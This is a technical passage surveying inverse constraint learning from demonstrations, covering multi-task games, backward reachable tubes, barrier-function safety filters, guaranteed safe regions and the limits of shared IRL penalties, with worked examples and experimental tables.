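$$\bar\epsilon=\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(c)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(c_i).$$

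This is how much better the constraint player would have done over $N$ rounds with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Learning theorists call it average regret, which has nothing to do with regret in the sense of reward lost on a task, so "hindsight gap" is a safer name here. The update above is a no-regret algorithm, which means that the gap goes to zero as the rounds accumulate. According to the theorem, at least one learned constraint leads to a policy $\pi$ with

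$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

The reward half is immediate. In every round the threshold is the expert's own cost, so the expert's policy is always among those allowed, and the best allowed policy cannot earn less. The safety half takes one line:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\ell_i(c^*)\ \le\ \max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\frac1N\sum_i\ell_i(c)\ =\ \bar\epsilon+\frac1N\sum_i\ell_i(c_i)\ \le\ \bar\epsilon.$$

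The first step holds because $c^*$ belongs to the class, and the last because each $\pi_i$ obeys the constraint of its own round. If the average is at most $\bar\epsilon$, at least one policy is too. (The last inequality in the printed proof has the learner and the expert the wrong way round, but the line before it is correct.)

The proof does not assume that the expert is optimal, as an anonymous reviewer pointed out to Kim and colleagues. A slow expert lowers the reward the learner is guaranteed to match but leaves the safety guarantee unchanged. This is consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues, which needs an optimal expert because it concerns whether an act the expert passed up really was unsafe. With a slow expert, the game may well treat harmless acts as unsafe, but the learner would still do no worse than the expert on that task.

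The theorem does not show which round is good. Kim and colleagues return the constraint that does best on validation data, but nobody can measure the true cost on those data. On the demonstrated task, the learner can avoid this problem by picking one of the $N$ policies at random at the start of each episode, because its expected cost then equals the average that the proof bounds. This gives the learner a safe policy for that task, but not a single constraint to use on a new one.

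### One constraint and a price for each task

The multi-task game keeps a single cost function and gives each of the $K$ tasks its own policy and its own price:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge0}\ \sum_{k=1}^K J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c).$$

In each round the learner solves $K$ constrained problems, one per task, and the constraint player then updates $c$ using the behaviour of the learner and the experts on all the tasks. The threshold is zero for every task, because a new task has no expert whose cost could set it. The constraint player may only choose cost functions under which every expert's total cost is at most zero. If the class of cost functions is rich enough, a zero threshold doesn't limit which constraints can be expressed, since any other threshold can be subtracted from the costs. In the three-action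 example, costs of $(1,0,0)$ with threshold 0.5 are equivalent to costs of $(0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$ with threshold 0.

Pooling repairs the mistake in that example. The learner gets the same three experts, from tasks 1, 2 and 3, that left the convex-hull method with a regret of 0.5. With zero cost, it plays A on tasks 1 and 2 and B on task 3. The constraint player needs to give A a high cost while keeping the cost of both mixtures, A with B and A with C, at or below zero. The best choice is a multiple of $(1,-1,-1)$. The only thing it forbids is playing A more than half the time, which is exactly the true constraint. A learner whose new reward is for C can now play C all the time without losing any reward.

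The extra reward comes from assuming that there is only one cost function. This assumption excludes the second constraint from the previous section, under which "always C" would be unsafe. Theorem 3.1 covers only the demonstrated task, but Kim and colleagues have a separate theorem for new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

The separate penalty weights matter because different tasks' rewards need not be on the same scale. With costs of $(1,0,0)$, the expert on task 1 is indifferent between A and B at a weight of 0.5. If that task's rewards are multiplied by ten, the right weight is 5, and the learner would always play A at the old weight. Kim and colleagues add that, because of this scaling, an impossibility result of Lindner and colleagues does not apply to their method.

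With one task, the constraint function $c$ and its multiplier $\lambda$ appear in the game only as the product $\lambda c$. If the class of constraint functions contains every positive multiple of its members, the learner can search directly for this product as a correction to the known reward, without solving the constrained inner problem. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reduction to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a web page about a follow-up project, describes the two problems as equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions and reports that the simpler method can match or outperform the constrained ones in simulation. With several tasks, a single correction would apply the same multiplier to all of them.

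### The ant and the maze

Kim and colleagues tested the single-task game on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which earns reward for moving in the positive $x$ direction. One constraint limits its speed to 0.75, and the other keeps it on one side of a sloping line, $0.5x-y\le0$. The experts were policies trained with the true constraint, and each experiment used 20 expert trajectories. The learned constraint was a linear function of the ant's velocity or position, which was already the right form, so the learner only had to find the parameters. It recovered them almost exactly. The learned policies earned at least as much reward as the experts, and their constraint violations approached the experts' level.

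Kim and colleagues simulated worse experts by adding random noise to every action. The learner no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but its policy still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe, as expected from Theorem 3.1.

They also compared their method with an adaptation of the method of Chou and colleagues, which samples trajectories that earn more than the expert's and finds a constraint that rules them out. With episodes of over 1,000 steps and a 30-dimensional state, sampling trajectories evenly was hopeless. They replaced it with a search over policies and replaced the original integer program with a least-squares fit. The results are averages over three seeds:

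| Constraint and method | Error in the constraint | Reward above the expert's | True cost above the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, game after 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, game after 10 rounds | 0.000 | 72 | −134 |
| Position, adapted Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | −385 | 1,958 |
| Velocity, game after 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | 244 |
| Velocity, game after 10 rounds | 0.006 | 47 | 22 |
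| Velocity, adapted Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | 28 | 135 |

The adapted method fits its constraint once, while the game does so repeatedly. On the velocity task, the two had nearly the same error after one fit, and the game's first policy was less safe than the adapted method's, so the game's later advantage on that task seems to come from repetition. The comparison is good evidence for iterating but weak evidence about the original method, which works differently and is designed to provide a different guarantee.

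The multi-task experiment is the ant maze from the first section, where only the network trained on all ten tasks together learned a constraint close to the real walls. Each task had two starting positions, and the learner never entered the real maze during training. A planner divided the maze into a 10×10 grid and computed a route of waypoints, and ready-made controllers, each trained to walk in one compass direction, moved the ant between them. Because the learner didn't solve the navigation problem with full reinforcement learning, the experiment shows that pooling tasks helps the constraint network, but not that the constrained inner loop works on many hard tasks. Kim and colleagues also evaluated the policies on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, with no goals held out.

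The implementation departs from the theory in other ways. The constraint player fits a neural network by regression to one target value for the learner's states and another for the expert's, and it weights all the data equally instead of by the Lagrange multiplier. The policies start from a copy of the expert's behaviour, and in the single-task runs the limit on constraint violation starts loose and tightens during training. Theorem 3.1 supports the approach, but its guarantee doesn't cover these runs because it assumes exact solutions and exact expectations.

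### Does the learner need the true constraint?

Kim and colleagues call exact recovery of the constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems. Two cost functions that differ only in states no expert visits fit the data equally well, and identifying the true one would take at least as many distinct saturating experts as there are state-action pairs. A learner also needs correct costs only in the places its rewards will lead it. Their experiments partly support this view. The noisy experts led to safe policies under an inexact constraint, and in the maze the learner matched the experts after one round, before it had identified all the walls.

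Zhang and colleagues aim to recover the true constraint, and they criticize learning-based methods for offering few guarantees of doing so. They learned maps of four small mazes, gave each map to the same route planner, and tried 20 starting points per seed. Their maps overlapped with the true obstacles by 0.707 on average, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method called ICSDICE. The share of steps that broke the real constraint was also lower in all four mazes, falling from 17.4% to 4.2% in one. A planner that can go anywhere the map allows will run into the map's mistakes. But accuracy and safety were only loosely linked, since the maze with the largest gain in overlap had the smallest drop in violations. The comparison did not include the multi-task game.

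*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) makes exact recovery look even harder. Suppose a car is driving towards a tree, too close and too fast to stop. Until it hits the tree, it is outside the failure set, the states in which the constraint is already broken. But it is already in the backward reachable tube, the states from which failure is inevitable. An expert who avoids the failure set forever must also avoid the tube, so the best policies are the same whichever of the two the expert means to avoid, and we cannot tell from demonstrations which one it is.

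Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game recovers the tube in one round. The unconstrained learner gets a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert gets the same bonus but avoids the tube, so it visits every state outside it. The best classifier for telling the two apart scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. This score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, which is inside the tube.

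In this proof, the reward affects the finite scores but not the forbidden set, which is everything the experts never visited. Forbidding all of it is the overcautious solution that Kim and colleagues set out to avoid, and it is correct here only because the experts visit every safe state. With enough varied demonstrations, then, a learner could find the tube without knowing the rewards. Knowing them should help most when the demonstrations miss some safe states.

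Qadri and colleagues ran the multi-task game on about 200 navigation tasks around a circular obstacle, once with an agile simulated car and once with a sluggish one. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a numerical solver computed, and the constraint for the sluggish car was larger. They stopped at about 200 tasks because every task needs its own reinforcement learning run in every round.

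If all tasks share the same dynamics, learning the tube instead of the failure set loses no reward, and it can speed up the search for a policy by ruling out early the states from which failure is unavoidable. But the constraint may not suit a machine with different dynamics. One learned from a very agile car is close to the failure set and works for a slower car, while one learned from a slow car makes an agile car avoid states it could easily escape. Kim and colleagues are right that a learner can act safely on familiar tasks without the true constraint, but their guarantee is not enough for a designer who wants to reuse the constraint on a different robot or read it as a description of the danger.

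### From a learned constraint to a safety filter

For some purposes the tube is the more useful thing to learn. Yang and Sibai, in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a variant of the multi-task method to build safety filters, which correct a controller's commands only when they are about to cause trouble. A control barrier function $B$ gives each state $x$ a number, and the states with $B(x)\ge0$ count as safe. In every such state there must be some control $u$ with

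$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. As $B$ approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so the system can stay in the safe region. The filter picks the control closest to the one the controller wanted that satisfies this inequality, which takes a small quadratic program at each step.

Yang and Sibai replace the known reward with a known reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. Their algorithm runs this controller with the current safety filter applied, then trains a constraint network to distinguish the resulting states from the experts'. It uses the network to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, trains the barrier function on those labels, and repeats the process. It no longer needs constrained reinforcement learning, but it needs the system's dynamics.

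They tested it on four simulated systems. The table compares their filter with one trained on the true safety labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each entry gives the percentage of collisions and then the percentage of successes:

| System | Learned constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
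| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Steered car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |

Yang and Sibai describe their filter as comparable to the one with true labels. That is fair for the pendulum and the car but not for the quadrotor, which collided more than ten times as often. Part of the gap comes from a shortcut that postpones training the barrier function until the last round; without it, the quadrotor's collisions fell to 9.3%. The filter is also very sensitive to the cutoff score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing the cutoff on validation data, but a designer who doesn't know the failure set cannot count collisions to choose it. They also describe a version for several tasks with different controllers, but their experiments use one reference controller per system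 and so test learning from passed-up behaviour more than pooling tasks.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) adapts the game to rules about the order of events, such as keeping a peg in contact with the surface while sliding it into a hole. No cost on single states can express such a rule. The constraint player uses a genetic algorithm to search for logical formulas, favouring short ones that all the expert trajectories satisfy and many of the learner's earlier trajectories break. They report fewer violations than earlier methods on four simulated tasks, with rewards close to the experts', and they transferred one learned rule to a real robot arm. They cite Kim and colleagues for convergence, but that theory assumes a convex class of constraints and a no-regret update. A set of logical formulas is not convex, and a genetic search is not guaranteed to be no-regret, so only the experiments support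 this version.

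## Keeping every constraint that fits the demonstrations

The game in the previous section ends with a single constraint, although many others may fit the demonstrations equally well. Chou and colleagues keep all the constraints that fit. A state is guaranteed safe if they all allow it, guaranteed unsafe if they all forbid it, and undecided otherwise.

The approach is mainly for hard constraints, so it can sort states instead of policies. The learner is given the dynamics, the start and goal of each task, and the task cost (the negative reward) that the expert minimises, such as path length.

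### From cheaper trajectories to unsafe cells

The 2018 method divides the states into a grid of cells and looks for labellings of the cells that fit the data.

1. Mark every cell that a demonstration passes through as safe.
2. For each demonstration, sample trajectories that have the same start and goal, obey the dynamics and have a lower task cost. If the expert was optimal, each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere.
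3. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and solve an integer program for labels that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration } j} O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper trajectory } k} O(z)\ge 1\qquad\text{for all } j \text{ and } k.$$

4. Take each cell that no demonstration visited, force its label to "safe", and solve the program again. If no labelling fits, the cell is guaranteed unsafe.

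Trajectories from all the tasks go into the same program, because the tasks share the constraint.

Step 2 samples trajectories with an algorithm called hit-and-run, which treats a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space. It starts from a trajectory with a lower task cost than the expert's, picks a random direction, and moves a random distance that way while staying within the set of feasible trajectories that have a lower cost than the expert's. Repeating this eventually samples the set evenly. With linear dynamics and a quadratic task cost, the set is an ellipsoid, and a quadratic equation gives the furthest possible move. With nonlinear dynamics, the algorithm has to try a distance and shorten it until the new trajectory is in the set, so it takes longer to cover the set.

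A long trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstration gives little information, because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. If it crosses ten cells between its start and goal, it rules out only one of the $2^{10}$ labellings, the one in which all ten are safe. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of a demonstration fixed and resample a short stretch of it. If only one point moves, its new cell must be unsafe, which can rule out half of the labellings. This works if the task reward adds up over steps, because raising the reward of one stretch then always raises the total.

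The cells of a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle can be labelled safe or unsafe in $2^{25}$ ways, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256. Treating trajectories with higher reward than the demonstrations as unsafe leaves three labellings, which differ only in two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. More tasks can't determine which, because no trajectory with higher reward than a demonstration passes through just one of the two.

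### What safe demonstrations can teach

Chou and colleagues prove a general limit on what a learner can learn this way. If the system moves at most $\Delta x$ in one step, the learner can be certain that a state is unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe set. To conclude that a state is unsafe, the learner needs a higher-reward trajectory on which it knows every other state to be safe. The states just before and after the unsafe state are then safe, so it is at most one step from a safe state. In continuous time the steps shrink to zero, so the learner can learn only the boundary of the unsafe set.

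Even on the boundary, the learner may be unable to identify some unsafe states. If the task cost is path length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no information about the states beside it. Along the long straight sides of an obstacle, every shortcut passes through more than one state inside the obstacle, so the learner cannot guarantee that any particular state there is unsafe.

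Without an assumption about the shape of the constraint, the guaranteed safe cells are exactly the ones the experts visited, because if the integer program has any solution, labelling every unvisited cell unsafe is also a solution. Knowing the task costs therefore doesn't enlarge the guaranteed safe region, just as knowing the rewards doesn't enlarge the set of guaranteed safe policies in the convex-hull method. The same reasoning shows that a cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when some sampled trajectory passes through it and otherwise only through visited cells, so step 4 doesn't require integer programming.

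Chou and colleagues can also pick the smoothest labelling that fits the demonstrations. This recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error in one experiment, but the labelling is a best guess with no guarantee.

### Assuming a shape for the unsafe set

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* replaces the grid with a vector $\theta$ that describes the unsafe set $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$, for example by the sides of a box. Let $\Theta_{\text{fit}}$ contain every $\theta$ for which all the demonstrations are safe and every trajectory with a better objective value than its demonstration has at least one unsafe state. The guaranteed unsafe states are the intersection of $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ over all $\theta$ in $\Theta_{\text{fit}}$, and the guaranteed safe states are the intersection of the complements. To test whether a state is guaranteed safe, the learner adds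 a constraint that the state is unsafe and solves the program again. The state is guaranteed safe if no $\theta$ fits.

A small example shows how a known shape lets the learner certify places nobody has visited. A cart has to park as close as possible to a target on a rail that runs from 0 to 10. It must not park between 4 and 7, though parking exactly at 4 or 7 is allowed. The learner knows that the unsafe set is a single interval without its endpoints, but not where it lies. The task cost is the squared distance to the target, and only the parking position matters. Three experts do three tasks:

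| Target | Expert parks at | Guaranteed safe so far | Guaranteed unsafe so far | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 to 4 | between 4 and 6 | 6 to 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 to 4 and 9 to 10 | between 4 and 6 | 6 up to 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 and 9 to 10 | between 4 and 6 | 6 up to 9 |

The expert with target 5 parked at 4 but would have preferred any position between 4 and 6, so all of these must be unsafe. Position 4 is safe, so the unsafe interval starts there and everything below it is safe. The expert with target 9 parked on its target, so the interval ends by 9. The expert with target 2 adds no information, because the learner had already certified position 2 as safe. A task with target 6.5 would have shown where the interval ends, because its expert would have parked at 7.

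Here the task costs do help to certify safe states, but only in combination with the single-interval assumption. Without the costs, the learner could certify only positions 2, 4 and 9, because the interval could lie in any of the gaps. It could also certify only those three if it had the costs but not the assumption.

The estimates are conservative, meaning that guaranteed safe states are safe and guaranteed unsafe states are unsafe, because the true $\theta$ fits the data and so is one of the parameters that have to agree. The guarantee also holds if the assumed form allows more pieces than the true unsafe set has, but it can fail if the form allows too few. If the rail had a second forbidden interval around 0.5, the learner above would wrongly certify that interval as safe. A learner that allowed for two intervals would certify only 2, 4 and 9, and the task with target 2 would no longer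 be redundant.

When the number of boxes that make up the constraint is unknown, the 2019 method adds them one at a time until some arrangement fits the demonstrations. This finds the smallest number that explains the data, but the true number may be larger. The data can't rule this out, because part of the constraint may never have affected an expert. Someone therefore has to supply an upper bound on the number of boxes. A loose bound keeps the guarantee valid, but the method can then certify less.

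If the unsafe set is convex, the convex hull of states known to be unsafe is also unsafe, which gives a quick inner approximation of the guaranteed unsafe region. Likewise, if the safe set is convex, the convex hull of known safe states is safe. Assuming a convex safe set is restrictive, because the midpoint between two safe positions on either side of an obstacle may lie inside the obstacle. The convex-hull method of Lindner and colleagues avoids this problem because it mixes policies instead of states.

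Systems that move continuously need a further condition. The learner stores only samples of each higher-reward trajectory, and the violation may fall between two of them. The program then has to mark a safe sample as unsafe. As a result, the guaranteed safe set may be wrong, although an appendix to the 2019 paper claims that it is still correct. For a counterexample, suppose a shortcut runs straight through a small hazard and on to a point P, the only sample on the shortcut that no expert has visited. Another expert has safely crossed the shortcut between the hazard and P. If the unsafe set is one box, the box must contain P but not the crossing, so it cannot contain the hazard, and the learner certifies the hazard as safe.

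Finer sampling prevents this. For the grid method, Chou and colleagues ask for at least one sample in every cell that a trajectory crosses and a grid that lines up with the edges of the unsafe set. Their continuous-time experiments ensured only that the grid lined up, and with a simulated car, the learner marked some safe cells near an obstacle as unsafe.

### Optimality conditions instead of sampling

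Sampling cheaper trajectories is difficult when the dynamics are complicated, and the conclusion that they are unsafe requires an expert who found nearly the best trajectory of all. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, require only that no small change would improve a demonstration. Under mild technical conditions, every such trajectory satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a trajectory $\xi$ with task cost $c$, an unknown constraint $g(\xi,\theta)\le0$ and known equations $h(\xi)=0$, such as the dynamics, these are

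$$g(\xi,\theta)\le0,\qquad h(\xi)=0,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda\,g(\xi,\theta)=0,$$

$$\nabla c(\xi)+\lambda\nabla g(\xi,\theta)+\nu^\top\nabla h(\xi)=0.$$

As in the game-theoretic method, the multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the task cost would fall if someone loosened the constraint. The condition $\lambda g=0$ makes $\lambda$ zero unless the trajectory touches the edge of the constraint. The last equation means that, to first order, any change that would lower the task cost breaks a constraint. The learner knows $\xi$, $c$ and $h$, and searches for values of $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ that satisfy the conditions for all the demonstrations. If the unsafe set is a union of boxes, this search is a mixed-integer linear program. The three regions have the same definitions as before, and the same proof shows that they are conservative.

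On the rail, the expert with target 5 stops at 4, where the task cost $(x-5)^2$ has slope −2, so moving right would lower the cost. The constraint $x\le4$ with $\lambda=2$ explains why the expert stops there, but so does a very narrow forbidden interval just to the right of 4. The positions between 4 and 6 are therefore no longer guaranteed unsafe.

Chou and colleagues prove that if the learner could sample every lower-cost trajectory, assuming local optimality would never reveal more unsafe states than assuming global optimality. In practice, sampling misses many of these trajectories, and the KKT method, which assumes only local optimality, learned more than sampling in their experiments with nonlinear dynamics. The KKT method can also handle partly unknown task costs, though this can only shrink the guaranteed regions.

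They tried it on a simulated robot arm that serves drinks, with five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and 15 unknown constraint parameters. Solving for one constraint took 17 seconds, and testing whether a single state was guaranteed safe or unsafe took about as long. The human demonstrations were only approximately optimal, so the program penalised departures from the KKT conditions instead of forbidding them. With penalties, the guarantee no longer holds, because there is no general rule for how far a slightly suboptimal trajectory departs from the conditions.

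The sampling method handles imperfect experts more cleanly. If a demonstration's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction $\delta$, the learner keeps only trajectories whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$. But this requires knowing $\delta$, and if $\delta$ is large, few trajectories remain to learn from.

### Planning with a belief over constraints

The guaranteed safe region can be so small or broken up that no route to the goal stays inside it. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* therefore keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the constraints that fit. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, removes every $\theta$ that violates the KKT conditions for some demonstration, and rescales the rest:

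$$b(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\Theta_{\text{fit}}}p(\theta')\,d\theta'}\ \text{ if }\theta\in\Theta_{\text{fit}},\qquad b(\theta)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

For unions of boxes, an algorithm computes $\Theta_{\text{fit}}$ by finding the largest box of parameter values that fit, removing it, and repeating until nothing is left. The planner can then minimise the task cost while keeping the probability that the route is safe at or above $1-\epsilon$, or look for the safest route. As the robot moves, it updates the belief with data from bump sensors or laser range-finders and plans again.

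After the three tasks on the rail, with globally optimal experts, we know only that the forbidden interval ends between 6 and 9. If the prior is uniform, parking at 8 is safe with probability 2/3. A cart with target 7.5 would have to park at 9 to be certain of safety, but could park at 8.7 if its designer accepted a 10% risk.

In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to cross a maze after five demonstrations that revealed five obstacles but little about their size. The average task cost was 1.28 for a planner that used the belief and 6.29 for one confined to the guaranteed safe region. In another, a quadrotor carried a load of uncertain weight past an uncertain obstacle. The planner that used the belief averaged 0.54 constraint violations, while one that avoided only the guaranteed unsafe region averaged 9.10. In both experiments, however, the test constraints were drawn uniformly from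 the set that fitted the demonstrations, which guaranteed that the belief was correct. The results show that the planner works well with a correct belief, but they don't show that real constraints follow such a belief.

In a third experiment, the belief was wrong. The robot arm's model contained one box-shaped obstacle, and the arm bumped into a second. The learner detected that no single box could explain the data and switched to two boxes, after which the arm reached its goal. Discovering an obstacle by hitting it is acceptable for an arm that can survive a bump, but not for a car.

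### How much the guarantees depend on

Unlike a single best guess, separating what is certain from what is undecided lets a designer see which places the demonstrations leave open and ask for a demonstration there. The approach also needs few demonstrations when the form of the constraint is known. Chou and colleagues recovered a limit on terrain steepness from one trajectory, and the 2019 method recovered limits on a quadrotor's three angular velocities from two.

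These small numbers depend on well-chosen tasks. The 2019 experiments used demonstrations selected to be informative about the constraint, and six were enough to recover a U-shaped obstacle exactly. With 35 random pairs of start and goal, the learner recovered less of the obstacle because many of the trips never came near it.

The guarantees also require more prior knowledge than those of the convex-hull method. If the task cost is wrong, or an expert is worse than the assumed $\delta$, the learner can treat harmless trajectories as unsafe. If the constraint has a fixed shape, this mistake can also cause errors in the safe region, as it did in the hazard example. The method fails more directly with a soft constraint, because an expert may occasionally enter a costly state, which the learner would mark as safe.

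The approach is therefore most useful for tasks such as moving a robot arm around fixed obstacles, where engineers know the dynamics, can compute near-optimal trajectories, and can say in advance that the forbidden region is a box or a few boxes. It can then certify places that no expert visited, with a proof that neither the convex hull nor the game provides. Nobody has written down the aims of ordinary drivers at a junction, so there the learner would have no task cost for comparing trajectories.

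## Inferring the rewards and the shared constraint together

A learner that doesn't know drivers' aims might estimate them from the same trips it uses to learn the constraint. Suppose a commuter always drives two kilometres around a factory yard, although the road through it is one kilometre. If she takes the shortest route on all her other trips, something probably forbids driving through the yard, but if she often takes long, pretty routes, that preference could explain the detour. Shah and colleagues have in mind drivers like these, who share speed limits and lane boundaries, though some want the shortest route and others the most pleasant one.

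An estimated reward can therefore partly substitute for the known reward used in the game-theoretic method, because it indicates which detours only a constraint can explain. The convex-hull method does not use rewards and treats both commuters alike.

Joint inference is difficult because either the reward or the constraint can explain the same behaviour. If a learner may choose any reward, it can always pick one that favours exactly what the expert did, and then it needs no constraint. Joint inference therefore requires a limit on the possible rewards, and the methods differ mainly in which limit they impose.

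### Why one shared penalty fails

The simplest approach is to add the constraint to every task's reward as a penalty $\hat c(s,a)$, then use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for rewards that make the experts' behaviour optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can fail, using a CMDP smaller than the three-action example. It has one state, two actions and $\gamma=0$. One cost function assigns a cost of 1 to action 1, another assigns a cost of 1 to action 2, and both thresholds are 0.5. A safe policy can therefore take each action at most half the time, so the only safe policy takes each with probability 0.5, whatever the reward.

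Proposition 1 concerns a single expert. IRL must give both actions the same reward, or the even mixture would not be optimal. But then always playing action 1, which is unsafe, is also optimal. This happens because an MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, while every safe policy here must randomise.

Many IRL algorithms add a bonus for randomness, which would make the even mixture the only optimum for this expert. But the bonus can't replace the constraint, because a learner with a new reward that favours action 2 would still play action 2 more than half the time.

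Proposition 2 concerns two experts and holds even if the learner knows both rewards. The first expert's rewards for the two actions are (1, 1) and the second's are (0, 1). Both play the even mixture, which is optimal only if the two actions have equal totals once the penalty is added:

$$1+\hat c_1=1+\hat c_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0+\hat c_1=1+\hat c_2.$$

The first equation requires $\hat c_1=\hat c_2$, and the second requires $\hat c_1$ to be larger by 1. No penalty satisfies both.

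This is the impossibility result that, according to Kim and colleagues, doesn't apply to their multi-task game, which subtracts $\lambda^k c$ from the reward $r^k$ of task $k$, with a separate $\lambda^k\ge0$ for every task. The even mixture is then optimal on task $k$ if

$$\lambda^k\,(c_2-c_1)=r^k_2-r^k_1.$$

The right-hand side is 0 for the first expert and 1 for the second. The cost $c=(0,1)$ with $\lambda^1=0$ and $\lambda^2=1$ satisfies both equations, so the reply works for this pair.

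It stops working if we add a third expert with rewards (1, 0), who also has to play the even mixture. For this expert, the right-hand side is −1. Since $\lambda^3$ can't be negative, $c_1$ must be larger than $c_2$, but the second expert requires the opposite. No single cost function fits all three experts, however the learner scales it.

This happens because there are two constraints. The limit on action 2 constrains the second expert, and the limit on action 1 constrains the third. A single cost function can't forbid both "always action 1" and "always action 2", because the experts' policy is an even mixture of the two and its cost is the average of theirs. If one has a higher cost than the experts' policy, the other has a lower cost. Using two cost functions, with a separate multiplier for each on every task, solves the problem.

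This is consistent with the theorems of Kim and colleagues, which assume that the true constraint is a single cost function in the learner's class, but it shows how much that assumption matters for soft constraints. Any number of hard constraints can be merged into one by adding up their costs, because a sum of non-negative costs is zero only if every cost is zero. This can fail for soft constraints. In the two-action example, the two costs always add up to 1 and so do the thresholds, so the merged constraint forbids nothing. The maze walls in the ant experiment are a hard constraint, so they don't raise this problem, but the driving simulation has four soft constraints with four thresholds.

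The example is even harder for a learner that doesn't know the rewards. All three experts behave identically, and the simplest explanation is that they like both actions equally and face no constraint. Given a new reward of (0, 1), this learner would always play action 2, which incurs twice the permitted cost. The convex hull of the three experts' behavior contains only the even mixture of the two actions, which is safe.

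### Learning a shared reward term anyway

A shared reward term is still an attractive idea, because it could capture the common sense that all the experts follow whatever they are doing. Lindner and colleagues tested three versions of it against their own method:

- Average IRL infers a separate reward for each demonstration and adds the average of these to the new task's reward.
- Shared Reward IRL splits each inferred reward into a part for the task and a part common to all tasks, and learns both at once.
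- Known Reward IRL receives the true task rewards and learns only the common part.

The experiments used 10×10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. None of the three methods learned safe policies, even on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrations. Known Reward IRL failed even though it had information that the convex-hull method lacks. The results were similar with two IRL algorithms.

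In the driving simulation, the IRL policies usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when Lindner and colleagues combined the learned penalty with a new reward. They suggest that the penalty was the wrong size for the new reward. In the two-action example, a penalty of 1 on action 2 is just enough to offset its higher reward for an expert with rewards (0, 1). If the new rewards are (0, 3), action 2 is still worth 2 more than action 1 after the penalty. A constraint with a threshold avoids this problem because the solver computes the right multiplier for each new task.

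These experiments are good evidence against a fixed penalty, but they don't test Kim and colleagues' game, which rescales the cost for each task.

Two related methods also stay close to IRL. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits each reward into a task-specific part and a shared part, but according to Kim and colleagues, the learner must be able to choose tasks or question the expert. Zhang and colleagues list *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) among the methods that can be adapted to unknown rewards or dynamics. Proposition 2 applies to any method that carries one fixed reward term over to every task, so such a method needs further assumptions to guarantee safety.

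Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool tasks for a different purpose. They want to predict, for example, how commuters with different preferences will change their routes when a train line closes. Their method recovers a separate reward for each of $N$ tasks and assumes that the experts' policies combine a small number $k$ of shared patterns:

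$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a|s)}{\pi_i(a_0|s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

Here $a_0$ is a fixed reference action, the patterns $\phi_j$ are the same for all tasks, and the weights $W_{ij}$ belong to task $i$. No single expert has to visit every state, because other experts' visits help determine the patterns there. Since different rewards can lead to the same policy, Tran and colleagues also fix in advance a weighted average of the rewards in each state. A formula then turns each policy into a single reward. The slow part of the calculation runs once per pattern instead of once per task. With 128 tasks, this made the method up to 13 times faster than a task-by-task alternative.

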